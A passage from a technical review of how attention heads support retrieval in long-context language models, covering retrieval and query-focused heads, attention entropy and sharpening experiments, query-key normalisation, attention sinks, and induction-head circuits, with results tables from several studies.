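Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance outside needle tests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy by up to 23.1% on questions about news articles too recent for the model to have memorised. It also impaired step-by-step reasoning, probably because each step has to refer back to the question. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly from memory.

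The model's errors changed as Wu and colleagues masked more retrieval heads. At first the model left out part of the needle, for example giving the sandwich but not the park. Later it invented answers. Some errors occurred even without masking. When the model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. In other cases they attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied from there. Attention can be concentrated in both cases, so even a known retrieval head can have low entropy and miss the needle. Wu and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them.

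Masking a head removes its values along with its attention, so it can't show that the attention pattern was what mattered. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) comes closer by changing what the heads can attend to. A 2-billion-parameter model first read the text normally and answered 50.3% of needle questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when the experimenters hid the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer, and rose to 85.7% when they let it attend only to the needle.

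The model had processed the text the same way each time, so the difference came from what it could attend to while answering. Many of the original errors therefore came from attention to other tokens. The remaining 14% of answers were wrong even when the model could attend only to the needle.

### Heads that attend without copying

A head that attends to "sandwich" while the model writes "lunch" gets no credit under Wu and colleagues' score. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question to the relevant passages, whether or not the model copies anything from them:

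score = (1/|q|) Σ_{t∈q} Σ_{j∈R} a_tj

Here q is the set of question tokens, |q| is their number, R is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and a_tj is the weight that question token t gives to token j. Unlike the retrieval score, this score uses the actual attention weights. Someone has to mark the relevant passages, but 70 questions about long chat histories were enough to select the heads.

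In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the 32 heads with the highest query-focused scores, about 3% of the total, made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads were found using needle tests. Only eight heads were on both lists. Copying is therefore only part of retrieval. Perhaps the query-focused heads locate the passage while the model reads the question, and the copying heads can copy from it only after that.

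The query-focused heads can also be used to find relevant passages. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ranked passages by the attention that 16 of these heads gave them. On the chat histories, the ten highest-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% when the ranking used every head. When they gave Llama only the top passages, it performed over 10% better than with the full text. Llama's attention had located evidence that the model didn't use well when the rest of the text was present.

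Attention doesn't have to be sharp to rank passages correctly, since a small advantage in weight is enough. *DySCO* (2026) tracked query-focused heads through increasingly long texts, in a task where each step requires a different fact. The heads kept ranking the right fact near the top but gave it less total weight as the texts grew. The earlier temperature experiments suggest that sharpening could help in this case, where attention disperses but the ranking stays intact.

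Other tasks may depend on other heads. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on texts that change a variable's value and then ask for the current one. Only two of the eight heads most important for this task were among the top sixteen retrieval heads, and across all heads, the ranking by importance for the task was unrelated to the ranking by retrieval.

### Heads that change from one token to the next

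The heads that retrieve also change from token to token, which a fixed list of retrieval heads doesn't show. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Wu and colleagues' copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied any given token, but 238 different heads copied at least one.

Lin and colleagues measured the turnover by dividing the number of heads active for both of two consecutive tokens by the number active for at least one. The result averaged 0.28 in this model, so two sets of 13 heads would share about six. In four other models, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

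They then ran the model once to see which heads were copying the next token, masked those heads and made the model generate the token again. This damaged needle retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list or at random. When they masked 20 heads per token, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, although several heads from the fixed list had become active in their place.

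The comparison favors the token-by-token method because it chooses heads based on which ones point to the token the model is about to write, while a fixed list can't adapt. So the experiment shows that the heads active at a given moment are hard to replace, but it doesn't show that the fixed list is poor at identifying the heads that usually matter.

A more practical test had mixed results. Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of several documents a model could see when answering a question. They compared predicting the best five heads at each step with using the same five throughout. Predicting the heads at each step raised the share of exactly correct answers from 39.8% to 45.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 42.8% to 38.4% in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. In the other three models, the gain was less than two percentage points, and in Llama-2-13B five random heads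 did nearly as well as either method.

This turnover makes average entropy harder to interpret, even for a known retrieval head, because an average over a whole answer mixes the few steps where the head copies a token with many others where it may attend to a sink.

### Training aimed at retrieval heads

If retrieval heads matter, training that strengthens them should improve long-context performance. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) masked the retrieval heads in a copy of a model and had both versions answer the same user prompts. They then trained the original to prefer its own answers to the copy's. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with other heads masked instead.

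The table gives scores out of 100 on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, at a context length of 128,000 tokens. The middle three columns show Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on individual tasks.

| Heads masked in the copy | Llama average | Recall of planted facts | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Qwen3-8B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 44.73 |
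| Non-retrieval heads | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 45.48 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 96.38 | 3.88 | 10.79 | 45.86 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 45.62 |

Llama's average rose by 2.28 points. Masking non-retrieval heads instead raised it by 0.79 points, so roughly 1.5 points seem to come from targeting retrieval heads. The largest relative gains were in citing sources (70%) and re-ranking passages (32%). Summarisation gained more points (5.64), but gained even more when the copy had other heads masked. On recall of planted facts, the task most like a needle test, the other versions improved more, though there was little room for improvement.

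The gain in Qwen3-8B was smaller. Masking random heads did slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length, but worse at every shorter length. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.78 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.59 at 64,000. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, as in Llama, because the other heads then can't make up for the masked ones. Four models are too few to establish this, but the explanation fits the way masking works.

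The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so practice with long texts can't explain the improvement. In Llama, the average retrieval score rose by 0.051 for the targeted heads and by 0.001 for the others, so the training changed the heads it was meant to change. Their attention may not have become sharper, though, because a head can raise its retrieval score just by ranking the right token first more often.

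### How few tokens a model needs

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tests how few tokens a model can attend to and still perform well. It uses top-k attention, in which each head uses only the k stored tokens with the highest logits. The experiments used versions of Llama-3-8B trained for long contexts. The table shows the share of tokens needed to reach 95% of normal performance on each type of RULER task, along with the average entropy of ordinary attention on that task.

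| Task | Share of tokens required | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 0.001% | 1.93 |
| Following variable assignments | 0.11% | 2.11 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 2.27 |
| Several needles | 0.27% | 2.33 |
| Finding common words | 8.87% | 2.68 |

At 128,000 tokens, 0.001% is about one token per head. One token per head was enough to find a needle even among a million tokens. Finding common words, whose evidence is spread throughout the text, required far more tokens per head.

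This is strong evidence that a model can retrieve a needle with extremely sparse attention, but the sparsity didn't locate the needle. Keeping one token per head lowers the entropy over the stored text to zero in every head, including heads whose top token is a sink or an irrelevant token. The model still answers correctly because some heads already rank the needle first. The restriction also applied only after the model had read the text with ordinary attention, so diffuse attention could have helped build the keys and values that made the needle easy to find.

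The correlation between entropy and the share required was 0.847. With only five task types, that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the tasks rank in the same order on both measures. Some of the underlying scores are also erratic. At 131,072 tokens, the average RULER score was 73.6 with 128 tokens per head but 58.5 with 8,192, compared with 75.2 for full attention.

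Even a perfect correlation here would only describe differences between tasks. When a task's evidence is in one place, the model needs few tokens and its attention tends to be concentrated, whether or not the concentration helps. Researchers have to compare right and wrong answers on the same task to find out whether attention explains success.

In one small experiment, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* measures where attention falls. When the model had to copy one of several Wikipedia articles, tokens in that article received more attention on average than tokens in the others. The paper doesn't compare successful copies with failed ones.

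### When the model attends to the evidence and still answers wrongly

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) made that comparison with the N-back task, which psychologists use to test human working memory. The model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. A common mistake is to accept a lure, which is a letter that matches one at the wrong distance, such as N+1 places back. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

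For each model, Gong identified the five heads with the most influence on the answer and checked whether they attended to the target letter's line at least as much as to the lines next to it. When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the target line. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In 41 to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already favored the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43%, their output favored the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

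When models accepted a lure, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target in 91 to 96% of cases. The heads attend to matching letters, and the lure's line contained one. The models still had the information needed to reject the lure. At N = 2, a simple classifier detected from the residual stream that the letter was in the wrong place in 95% of these cases.

Gong then changed the models and measured the effect on d′, a score for how well their answers separate matches from non-matches. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and the unmodified models had a median of 0.91 at N = 4.

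| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (temperature 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads (temperature 2) | −0.32 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the non-target items are | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the residual stream of the same size | −0.03 |

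Blurring the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, while sharpening barely helped. If a head already attends mostly to the target, sharpening can remove only the small contribution from other tokens. Many other heads also write information about the other letters into the residual stream, and sharpening three heads doesn't change that. Blurring requires knowing the target in advance, so it is useful only as an experiment.

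These sequences had only 24 letters, so there was little dispersion for sharpening to correct. The test for whether attention was on target was also lenient, because the target's line only had to match its two neighbours and could still have a small share of all the attention. The results leave open whether sharpening helps in long texts, but they do show that a model can answer incorrectly even when its attention reaches the right item.

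Several studies of longer or richer inputs found similar failures. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found that, in models that read text from images, attention to the evidence was only slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *SelfElicit* (2025) reports that language models' attention picks out the relevant sentences whether or not the answer is correct, and that highlighting those sentences in the text improved the answers. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) found that attention can also mark relevant facts that never appear in the model's written reasoning. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) found that attention in speech models was no more diffuse in failed cases than in successful ones.

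Liu found contrary evidence in tests with rival codes. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% when the same amount of text consisted of similar statements, including rival codes. Accuracy barely dropped until the true statement's share of attention in the eight chosen heads fell to about 0.35, roughly half its share in a short text, and then dropped steeply. This suggests that the model failed because too little attention reached the evidence, but Liu didn't alter the attention to test this. Liu predicts that sharpening will help most when it keeps the evidence's share above that threshold.

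Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measures attention. Liu used only selected heads, while an average over many heads could stay high even if the few that matter had shifted to a rival statement. But some of the disagreement is probably real, because rival statements draw attention away from the evidence, whereas other tasks become difficult only after the model has found it. *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests whether models that read images and text cite the right evidence, concludes that high attention was necessary but not sufficient in one 7-billion-parameter model. *LongCrafter* (2026) found that training models on questions built around linked pieces of evidence raised both their attention to the evidence and their accuracy, but did not vary the two separately.

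Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. In *When Context Changes*, two models often gave a variable's old value, although a classifier could read the current value from each model's internal state. Only the Qwen model clearly shifted its attention towards the old value when it made this mistake.

Models fail to find the evidence much more often on some tasks than on others. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) sorted errors automatically by the model's behaviour, without looking at attention. On a controlled test, Qwen3-14B failed to locate the evidence in 23.5% of cases. In another 44.5%, it located the evidence but failed to combine the pieces or turn them into an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, it failed to locate the evidence in only 0.5% of cases but got 45%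 of the questions wrong.

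## Do models with lower attention entropy retrieve better?

If models find distant tokens through sharp attention, those with lower attention entropy should do better on needle tests. An early comparison supported this. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) tested Llama-2-7B with several methods that extend its usable context by adjusting its rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. As the texts got longer, entropy rose and the model missed more needles.

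This correlation is weak evidence because entropy tends to rise with length, and long texts are also harder for other reasons. The study also compared models at a fixed length. Further training on long texts lowered entropy at 64,000 tokens to mostly below 5, while training on the same number of tokens in shorter texts barely changed it. But training on long texts also changes much else about a model. A fairer test would compare models that had the same training and differ only in how their attention works.

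### Fewer, wider heads

Tokui and colleagues trained such models, dividing each layer's attention parameters among either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. A head's width is the number of dimensions in its query, key and value vectors. In their models with 0.6 billion parameters, each full-attention layer had 16 heads of width 128, 8 of width 256 or 4 of width 512. All three versions had essentially the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation.

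Tokui and colleagues pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then continued pretraining on 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. They trained each small model three times and a 3-billion-parameter version of each design once. The scores below are averages over RULER's 13 tasks at seven lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Head width | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | 3-billion model |
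|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25.50 | 40.07 | 28.19 | 31.25 | 7.75 | 35.93 |
| 256 | 37.98 | 37.05 | 31.34 | 35.46 | 3.60 | 36.72 |
| 512 | 40.77 | 47.28 | 35.58 | 41.21 | 5.86 | 50.93 |

The runs vary so much that the best one at width 128 beat the worst at width 512, and a ten-point difference between two groups of three such runs would not be statistically significant by standard tests. The advantage of width 512 is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it had the highest average at every length in both model sizes. It also scored higher than width 128 after the larger models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, with 58.49 against 48.28.

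Width had little effect on pretraining loss or short-text performance. The small models finished initial pretraining with losses of 1.908, 1.908 and 1.913, and the larger ones averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 on eight short-text benchmarks. So the models predict text about equally well and differ mainly in retrieval, which makes them useful for testing what entropy explains.

Two further designs varied the width of queries and keys separately from the width of values. Eight heads with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128 averaged 37.78. Swapping the widths lowered the average to 31.28, no better than ordinary narrow heads. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, so the bottleneck in narrow heads seems to be choosing the right tokens, more than passing on their content. However, a head can choose better tokens without its attention becoming any sharper.

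### Similar entropy, different scores

Continual pretraining lowered average entropy at every width, in texts of both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Width 128 ended with the highest entropy and the lowest RULER score, as the sharpening account predicts. Widths 256 and 512 ended with similar entropy, but their scores differ by 5.75 points.

Tokui and colleagues computed entropy on six needle tasks, but the RULER average also includes seven other tasks, so some of the difference in scores may come from tasks where they didn't measure entropy.

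Averaging over heads is a bigger problem. All three designs have similar numbers of retrieval heads, but very different numbers of heads in total.

| Head width | Retrieval heads (mean of three runs) | All full-attention heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.0 | 96 | 7% |
| 256 | 8.3 | 48 | 17% |
| 512 | 6.3 | 24 | 26% |

If every retrieval head had an entropy of 1 nat during retrieval and every other head had 5, the model's average would be 4.7 nats at width 128, 4.3 at width 256 and 3.9 at width 512, even though each type of head would be equally sharp in all three models. By this reasoning, the measured average should have been lower at width 512 than at width 256. Since it wasn't, either the retrieval heads are less sharp at width 512 or the other heads are more diffuse. Reporting entropy for the retrieval heads alone would distinguish these explanations.

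The number of retrieval heads does not predict the score either. At each width, the best of the three runs had the fewest retrieval heads or tied for the fewest. At width 512, the run with four retrieval heads scored 47.28 and the run with nine scored 40.77. Three runs per width are too few to conclude that fewer heads are better, but there is no sign that more heads help.

### Sharpening alone, and training with frozen attention

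Tokui and colleagues also tested the models before continual pretraining, both unmodified and with their attention logits multiplied by a factor that grows with position. The factor is 1.27 at 32,768 tokens and 1.51 at 262,144. This scaling sharpens attention without any training, as lowering the temperature would.

In another version of continual pretraining, they froze the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and head outputs in every layer, and trained everything else. The table gives the average RULER score over three runs.

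| Head width | Before continual pretraining | Logits scaled, no training | Trained with attention matrices frozen | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.91 | 29.07 | 29.06 | 31.25 |
| 256 | 17.80 | 29.64 | 33.61 | 35.46 |
| 512 | 23.52 | 31.54 | 38.89 | 41.21 |

Scaling the logits raised scores by 8 to 12 points, which is 82% of the gain from full continual pretraining at width 128, 67% at width 256 and 45% at width 512. This is better evidence for sharpening than any of the entropy averages, because the scaling changed nothing else directly. It also fits with the failure of a lower temperature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on long texts. The models here had seen only 4,096 tokens at a time, so they had more dispersion to correct.

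At widths 128, 256 and 512, training with frozen attention matrices changed the average by −0.01, 3.97 and 7.35 points relative to the scaled models. Training the matrices as well added only about 2 more points at each width. Tokui and colleagues conclude that wide heads help mainly by letting the rest of the model, such as the embeddings and feedforward layers, adapt better to long texts.

Whether the gain rises steadily with width depends on the baseline. Measured from the unscaled models, frozen training gained 10.15 points at width 128, 15.80 at width 256 and 15.37 at width 512, so the gain did not grow between the two larger widths. The −0.01 at width 128 is also an average of three very different runs, which changed by −5.13, 7.09 and −1.98 points.

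Attention can still change when the matrices are frozen, because the vectors that enter each layer can change, and so can a set of learned factors that multiply the queries and keys. Tokui and colleagues left those factors trainable so that the size of the logits could adapt. Entropy fell in the frozen runs, though less than in full training. The experiment shows that most of the benefit doesn't require changing the attention matrices, but sharper or better-aimed attention could still be responsible for it.

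### Did attention move to different tokens?

Tokui and colleagues tested whether continual pretraining had moved attention to other tokens. For each head and query, they ranked all visible tokens by attention weight before and after the pretraining, replaced every rank beyond 10,000 with 10,001, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the order of the top 10,000 did not change.

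Full training reordered tokens more than frozen training did, but the differences between widths were small. At 64,000 tokens, attention changed more at width 256 than at width 512, even though width 256 scored lower. Greater reordering therefore doesn't explain why wide heads score higher.

However, the test barely detects the change that matters most for retrieval. Suppose that in a text of 32,768 tokens, a one-token needle rises from 500th place to first and the other tokens keep their order. The head now finds the needle it had missed, but the correlation falls by only about 0.0000005. Thousands of irrelevant tokens swapping ranks would have a much larger effect. The needle's own rank or share of attention would be a better measure.

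Tokui and colleagues then looked at the residual stream. They stacked the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix and computed its singular values σ_i, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they calculated the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

This is the same formula as the effective number of attended tokens, exp(H), with directions in place of tokens.

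Models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in their middle layers. The difference was present before continual pretraining and remained when the attention matrices were frozen. A residual stream that uses more directions might keep a needle more distinct from similar text, which would make the needle easier for a query to pick out.

That explanation is still a guess. Effective rank describes all the tokens in the prompt, so it can rise without the needle becoming more distinct. Tokui and colleagues also averaged the singular values over the three runs before calculating it, so we can't tell whether runs with a higher effective rank scored better. No experiment changed the effective rank and measured the effect on retrieval.

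### Twenty-six models with small differences

Bertsch and colleagues compared a wider range of designs. Their 26 models, which they call OlmPool, have 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters. Each read 140 billion tokens of the same data and then 10 billion more in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The models differ mainly in four design choices that developers of well-known open models have made:

- **Normalisation.** Some models rescale queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which makes training more stable. The models also differ in whether they normalise the input or the output of each layer's components.
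- **Grouped-query attention.** Several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory.
- **Sliding windows.** Three of every four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.
- **Length of the pretraining texts.** Some models pretrain on 4,096 tokens at a time, others on 8,192.

On HELMET at 32,000 tokens, the models' scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Random variation can't account for a range that wide, since four pairs of models that differ only in their random initialisation were 1.2 to 4.5 points apart. (In the table of RULER scores, two very different models have identical results at all five lengths, which looks like a copying error, so HELMET is safer to rely on.)

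Most of the choices did little harm alone but much more together. Sliding windows lowered scores by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The number of these four choices a model used explained 67% of the variance in HELMET scores. Even after training on 50 billion tokens of long texts, the worst design scored lower than a design like Llama 3 did after one billion.

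To see how attention differed, Bertsch and colleagues ran the models on 100 long documents, including books, government reports and legal texts. They measured entropy at four positions, from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens into each document. They also measured the share of attention that went to the first 100 tokens, which they treated as the sink.

Models with stronger sinks tended to score higher on HELMET, and sink strength explained 38% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.38). This is surprising because researchers often try to remove sinks. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models without strong sinks have no good way to get rid of surplus attention, which makes them worse at using long texts.

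Much of that correlation may come from query-key normalisation, because the models with it had both weaker sinks and lower scores. The 18 models that use it averaged 43.0 on HELMET, against 50.6 for the eight that don't. Whether a model uses it explains about 30% of the variance, nearly as much as sink strength does. Sliding windows complicate the comparison further, since they also weakened the sinks in the remaining full-attention layers. But one model with sliding windows scored 53.7, the third-highest result, so a strong sink doesn't seem to be essential.

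Attention to the relevant tokens should predict retrieval better than either sinks or entropy. Bertsch and colleagues hid needles in the same documents and measured how much attention the needles received at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. This correlated at most slightly with the models' scores. Retrieval-head scores, measured while the models wrote their answers, were very low for all models and differed little between designs. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training to form clear retrieval heads, or that something else governs long-context ability this early in training. The OlmPool results are therefore weak evidence that attention to the needle is unimportant.

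### Does query-key normalisation raise or lower entropy?

Query-key normalisation limits how large the logits can get. In the version that treats each head separately, the normalised query is

q̂ = γ_q q / RMS(q)

where RMS(q) is the root mean square of the query's entries and γ_q is a learned vector of factors, one per dimension. Keys get the same treatment. If all the factors are 1, a query and a key of width d both have length √d, so their dot product is at most d. Dividing by √d then gives a logit of at most √d.

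For a head of width 128, this maximum is 11.3. If every other token had a logit of 0, one token among 128,000 could get at most 39% of the attention. Training can raise the limit by enlarging the factors, so normalisation makes sharp attention harder but not impossible. Another version normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, which lets some heads have longer queries than others. Models that normalised each head separately did slightly worse, as expected from this argument.

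How much normalisation hurt performance depended heavily on the rest of the model. These are HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens for two families of otherwise matched models.

| Design | No query-key normalisation | With it | With it, and layer normalisation moved to the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, no sliding windows | 52.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Sliding windows, no grouped-query attention | 53.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

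Query-key normalisation alone lowered the score by only one point in the first family, less than a change of random initialisation can, but by more than seven points in the second.

Bertsch and colleagues contradict the work they cite on how query-key normalisation affects entropy and whether high entropy is good. Their heading describes high entropy and strong sinks as good signs and claims that normalisation reduces both. The sentence below it cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that normalisation raises entropy and suggested that the flatter attention makes long texts harder to use. Bertsch and colleagues plot the entropy of their models but don't state the values or discuss the disagreement, so the effect of normalisation on entropy in their models is unclear.

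Their other results fit more easily with the direction that Yang and colleagues found. Models with normalisation gave less attention to the sink, which on its own tends to raise entropy. For total entropy to fall, the rest of the attention would have to become much sharper. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a single sink token and the rest has an entropy of 8 nats, for a total of about 3.9 nats. If the sink's share drops to 30%, total entropy falls only if the entropy of the rest goes below about 4.7 nats, which would reduce the effective number of tokens sharing that attention from about 3,000 to about 100.

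Attention that sharp could be aimed at something irrelevant, such as the most recent words. But models with normalisation also gave the needle less attention, so nothing suggests that they became much more selective. Normalisation probably raised entropy in OlmPool too. If so, the lower-scoring models had more diffuse attention, and the claim that high entropy is a good sign would be wrong. We can't count OlmPool as evidence for or against the sharpening account until the values are available.

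The models that Tokui and colleagues trained have all four features that did harm in OlmPool. They normalise each head's queries and keys separately, share keys and values between heads, use sliding windows and start with texts of 4,096 tokens. The normalisation limits how large a logit can be. With the learned factors at 1, this limit rises from 11.3 at width 128 to 16 at width 256 and 22.6 at width 512. Some of the benefit of wide heads may come from loosening this limit, which models without the normalisation don't have. This can't explain all of the benefit, because widths 256 and 512 had similar entropy.

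### Comparing averages between architectures

Some differences in average entropy have nothing to do with retrieval. A head with a window of 4,096 tokens can't have an entropy above 8.3 nats, while a head that attends over 32,000 tokens can reach 10.4. Adding sliding windows therefore tends to lower a model's average entropy, even though it stops most layers from attending to distant text. In OlmPool, windows also weakened the attention sinks in the layers without windows, which would tend to raise entropy there, so the overall average could rise or fall.

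The choice of text also matters. Bertsch and colleagues measured entropy on ordinary documents, while Tokui and colleagues measured it at the start of an answer to a needle question. A design could have diffuse attention on ordinary documents and sharp attention when it starts an answer, so the results don't really conflict.

Within a single model, heads with higher attention entropy can retrieve better. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) examined models in which half the heads use rotary position embeddings and half have no position encoding. The heads without position encoding had higher entropy on books, but also a higher hit rate in a test of whether attention finds the right information. The study concludes that these heads roughly locate information across the whole text.

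It also added random noise to each kind of attention. Noise in the heads with rotary embeddings reduced long-context performance more than the same noise in the heads without them. Perhaps the diffuse heads find the right region and the rotary heads do more precise work within it, although diffuse attention may simply tolerate noise better. If the heads do divide the work this way, lowering the entropy of all of them could make retrieval worse.

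### How retrieval heads change during continual pretraining

Comparing checkpoints from one model's training avoids the differences between architectures. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. They extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens over 200 billion tokens of training and calculated every head's retrieval score at six points during it.

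After the first 20 billion tokens, the top 30 heads by retrieval score still included 24 of the original 30. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29 of the 30 stayed the same. The average score of the original retrieval heads rose, and more heads passed the threshold of 0.1. Continual pretraining therefore mostly strengthened existing retrieval heads, as Wu and colleagues had inferred from comparing finished models, though higher retrieval scores don't necessarily mean sharper attention.

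The heads' average score correlated at 0.90 with the model's results on RULER's question-answering tasks after fine-tuning. This is limited evidence, because there were only six checkpoints and both measures tended to improve with training. On another benchmark, LongBio, the correlation was 0.62 and not statistically significant.

A separate experiment by Liang and colleagues bears more directly on dispersion. They added text before the needle but not after it, so the number of competing tokens grew while the distance to the needle stayed the same. Before continual pretraining, the added text made the model less certain of the right answer. After continual pretraining, the added text had much less effect at most distances. Sharper attention would produce this result, but so would a better ranking of the needle against the other text, and Liang and colleagues didn't measure entropy.

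Simple needle tests can miss this kind of progress. Hunyuan-A13B answered every needle question correctly after training on 50 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the right answer kept rising until about 150 billion. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on almost 100 billion tokens in texts of 32,000 tokens. Its average RULER score was still rising at the end of training, mainly because of needle tasks of medium difficulty.

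| RULER task at 32,000 tokens | After about 4 billion tokens | After about 99 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find one needle among similar ones | 51.20 | 71.20 |
| Find several values for one word | 10.20 | 28.75 |
| Find the values for several words | 18.75 | 45.00 |

Scores on the easiest needle task stayed at the maximum throughout, and scores on the hardest stayed near zero. Qiao and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, so we can't tell from their results whether the retrieval heads were still changing while scores rose.

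The models with heads of width 256 had an average of 8.3 retrieval heads both before continual pretraining, with their logits scaled, and after it. Eight of these heads were the same, but the models' average RULER score rose from 29.64 to 35.46. Tokui and colleagues identified the heads using single needles, so a head could already qualify and still get better at telling the right needle from several similar ones.

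## How can analysis of the residual stream show what a head has found?

A high retrieval score shows that a head attends to the needle, but not which property of the needle raised its logit or what the head then added to the residual stream. Suppose the text says that the secret code of the river is 4821. A head might attend to 4821 because "river" comes before it, or only because it is the one number in the text. It might then pass on the digits, or just the fact that a number is present. Heads that differ in these ways could have the same entropy.

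Which tokens a head attends to depends on its queries and keys, called its QK circuit. What it moves from those tokens depends on W_V and W_O, its OV circuit. The two are separate in the formula, but training seems to shape them together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 interpretable features. Features that could learn what to move and how to move it at the same time mostly worked better than features learned without regard to attention. When each feature was restricted to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. Several heads may therefore share one operation, in which case a single head's weights reveal only part of it. The team describes these results as preliminary.

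### How an induction head finds its target

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". Induction heads make this kind of copying possible, and Elhage and colleagues worked out how they do it in small models with two layers of attention and nothing else:

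1. At "Sally", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes a record of "Aunt" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", a later head forms its query from "Aunt". The key at "Sally" contains the record of "Aunt", so query and key match and "Sally" gets a high logit.
3. The later head's W_V and W_O copy the identity of "Sally" and raise its score as the next token.

Let M be the product W_O W_V of the first-layer head, and suppose this head puts all its weight on the previous token. For a query at position q and a key at position k, the later head's logit then contains the term

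(W_Q x_q) · (W_K M x_(k−1)) / √d

where d is the width of the head. After training, this term is large when the tokens at q and k−1 are the same. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

The account was tested on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When a token had not occurred before, these heads attended to the first token and added almost nothing. A later correction complicated the account by reporting that a software bug had hidden some connections between heads, and that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

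Sharp attention in an induction head therefore results from a match that an earlier layer prepared. Suppose the match adds 14 to the right token's logit when the earlier head puts all its weight on the previous token, and proportionally less otherwise. If 128,000 other tokens have a logit of 0, and the right token's logit is 14, the induction head gives the right token 90% of its attention. If the earlier head puts only half its weight on the previous token, the right token's logit falls to 7 and it gets 0.8% of the attention. The induction head's matrices are the same in both cases. This may be one way entropy fell in the models that Tokui and colleagues trained with frozen attention matrices.

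### A head that goes by position

The first-layer head in this circuit attends to the previous token because of its position, whatever that token is. Such heads are common. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more, on average, to the previous token than to any other relative position.

The main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small must get their precision from something other than the learned vectors the model adds to tokens to mark their positions. A head could in principle find the previous token by matching its query to that token's position vector. But averaging these vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbours share one, hardly changes the heads' attention.

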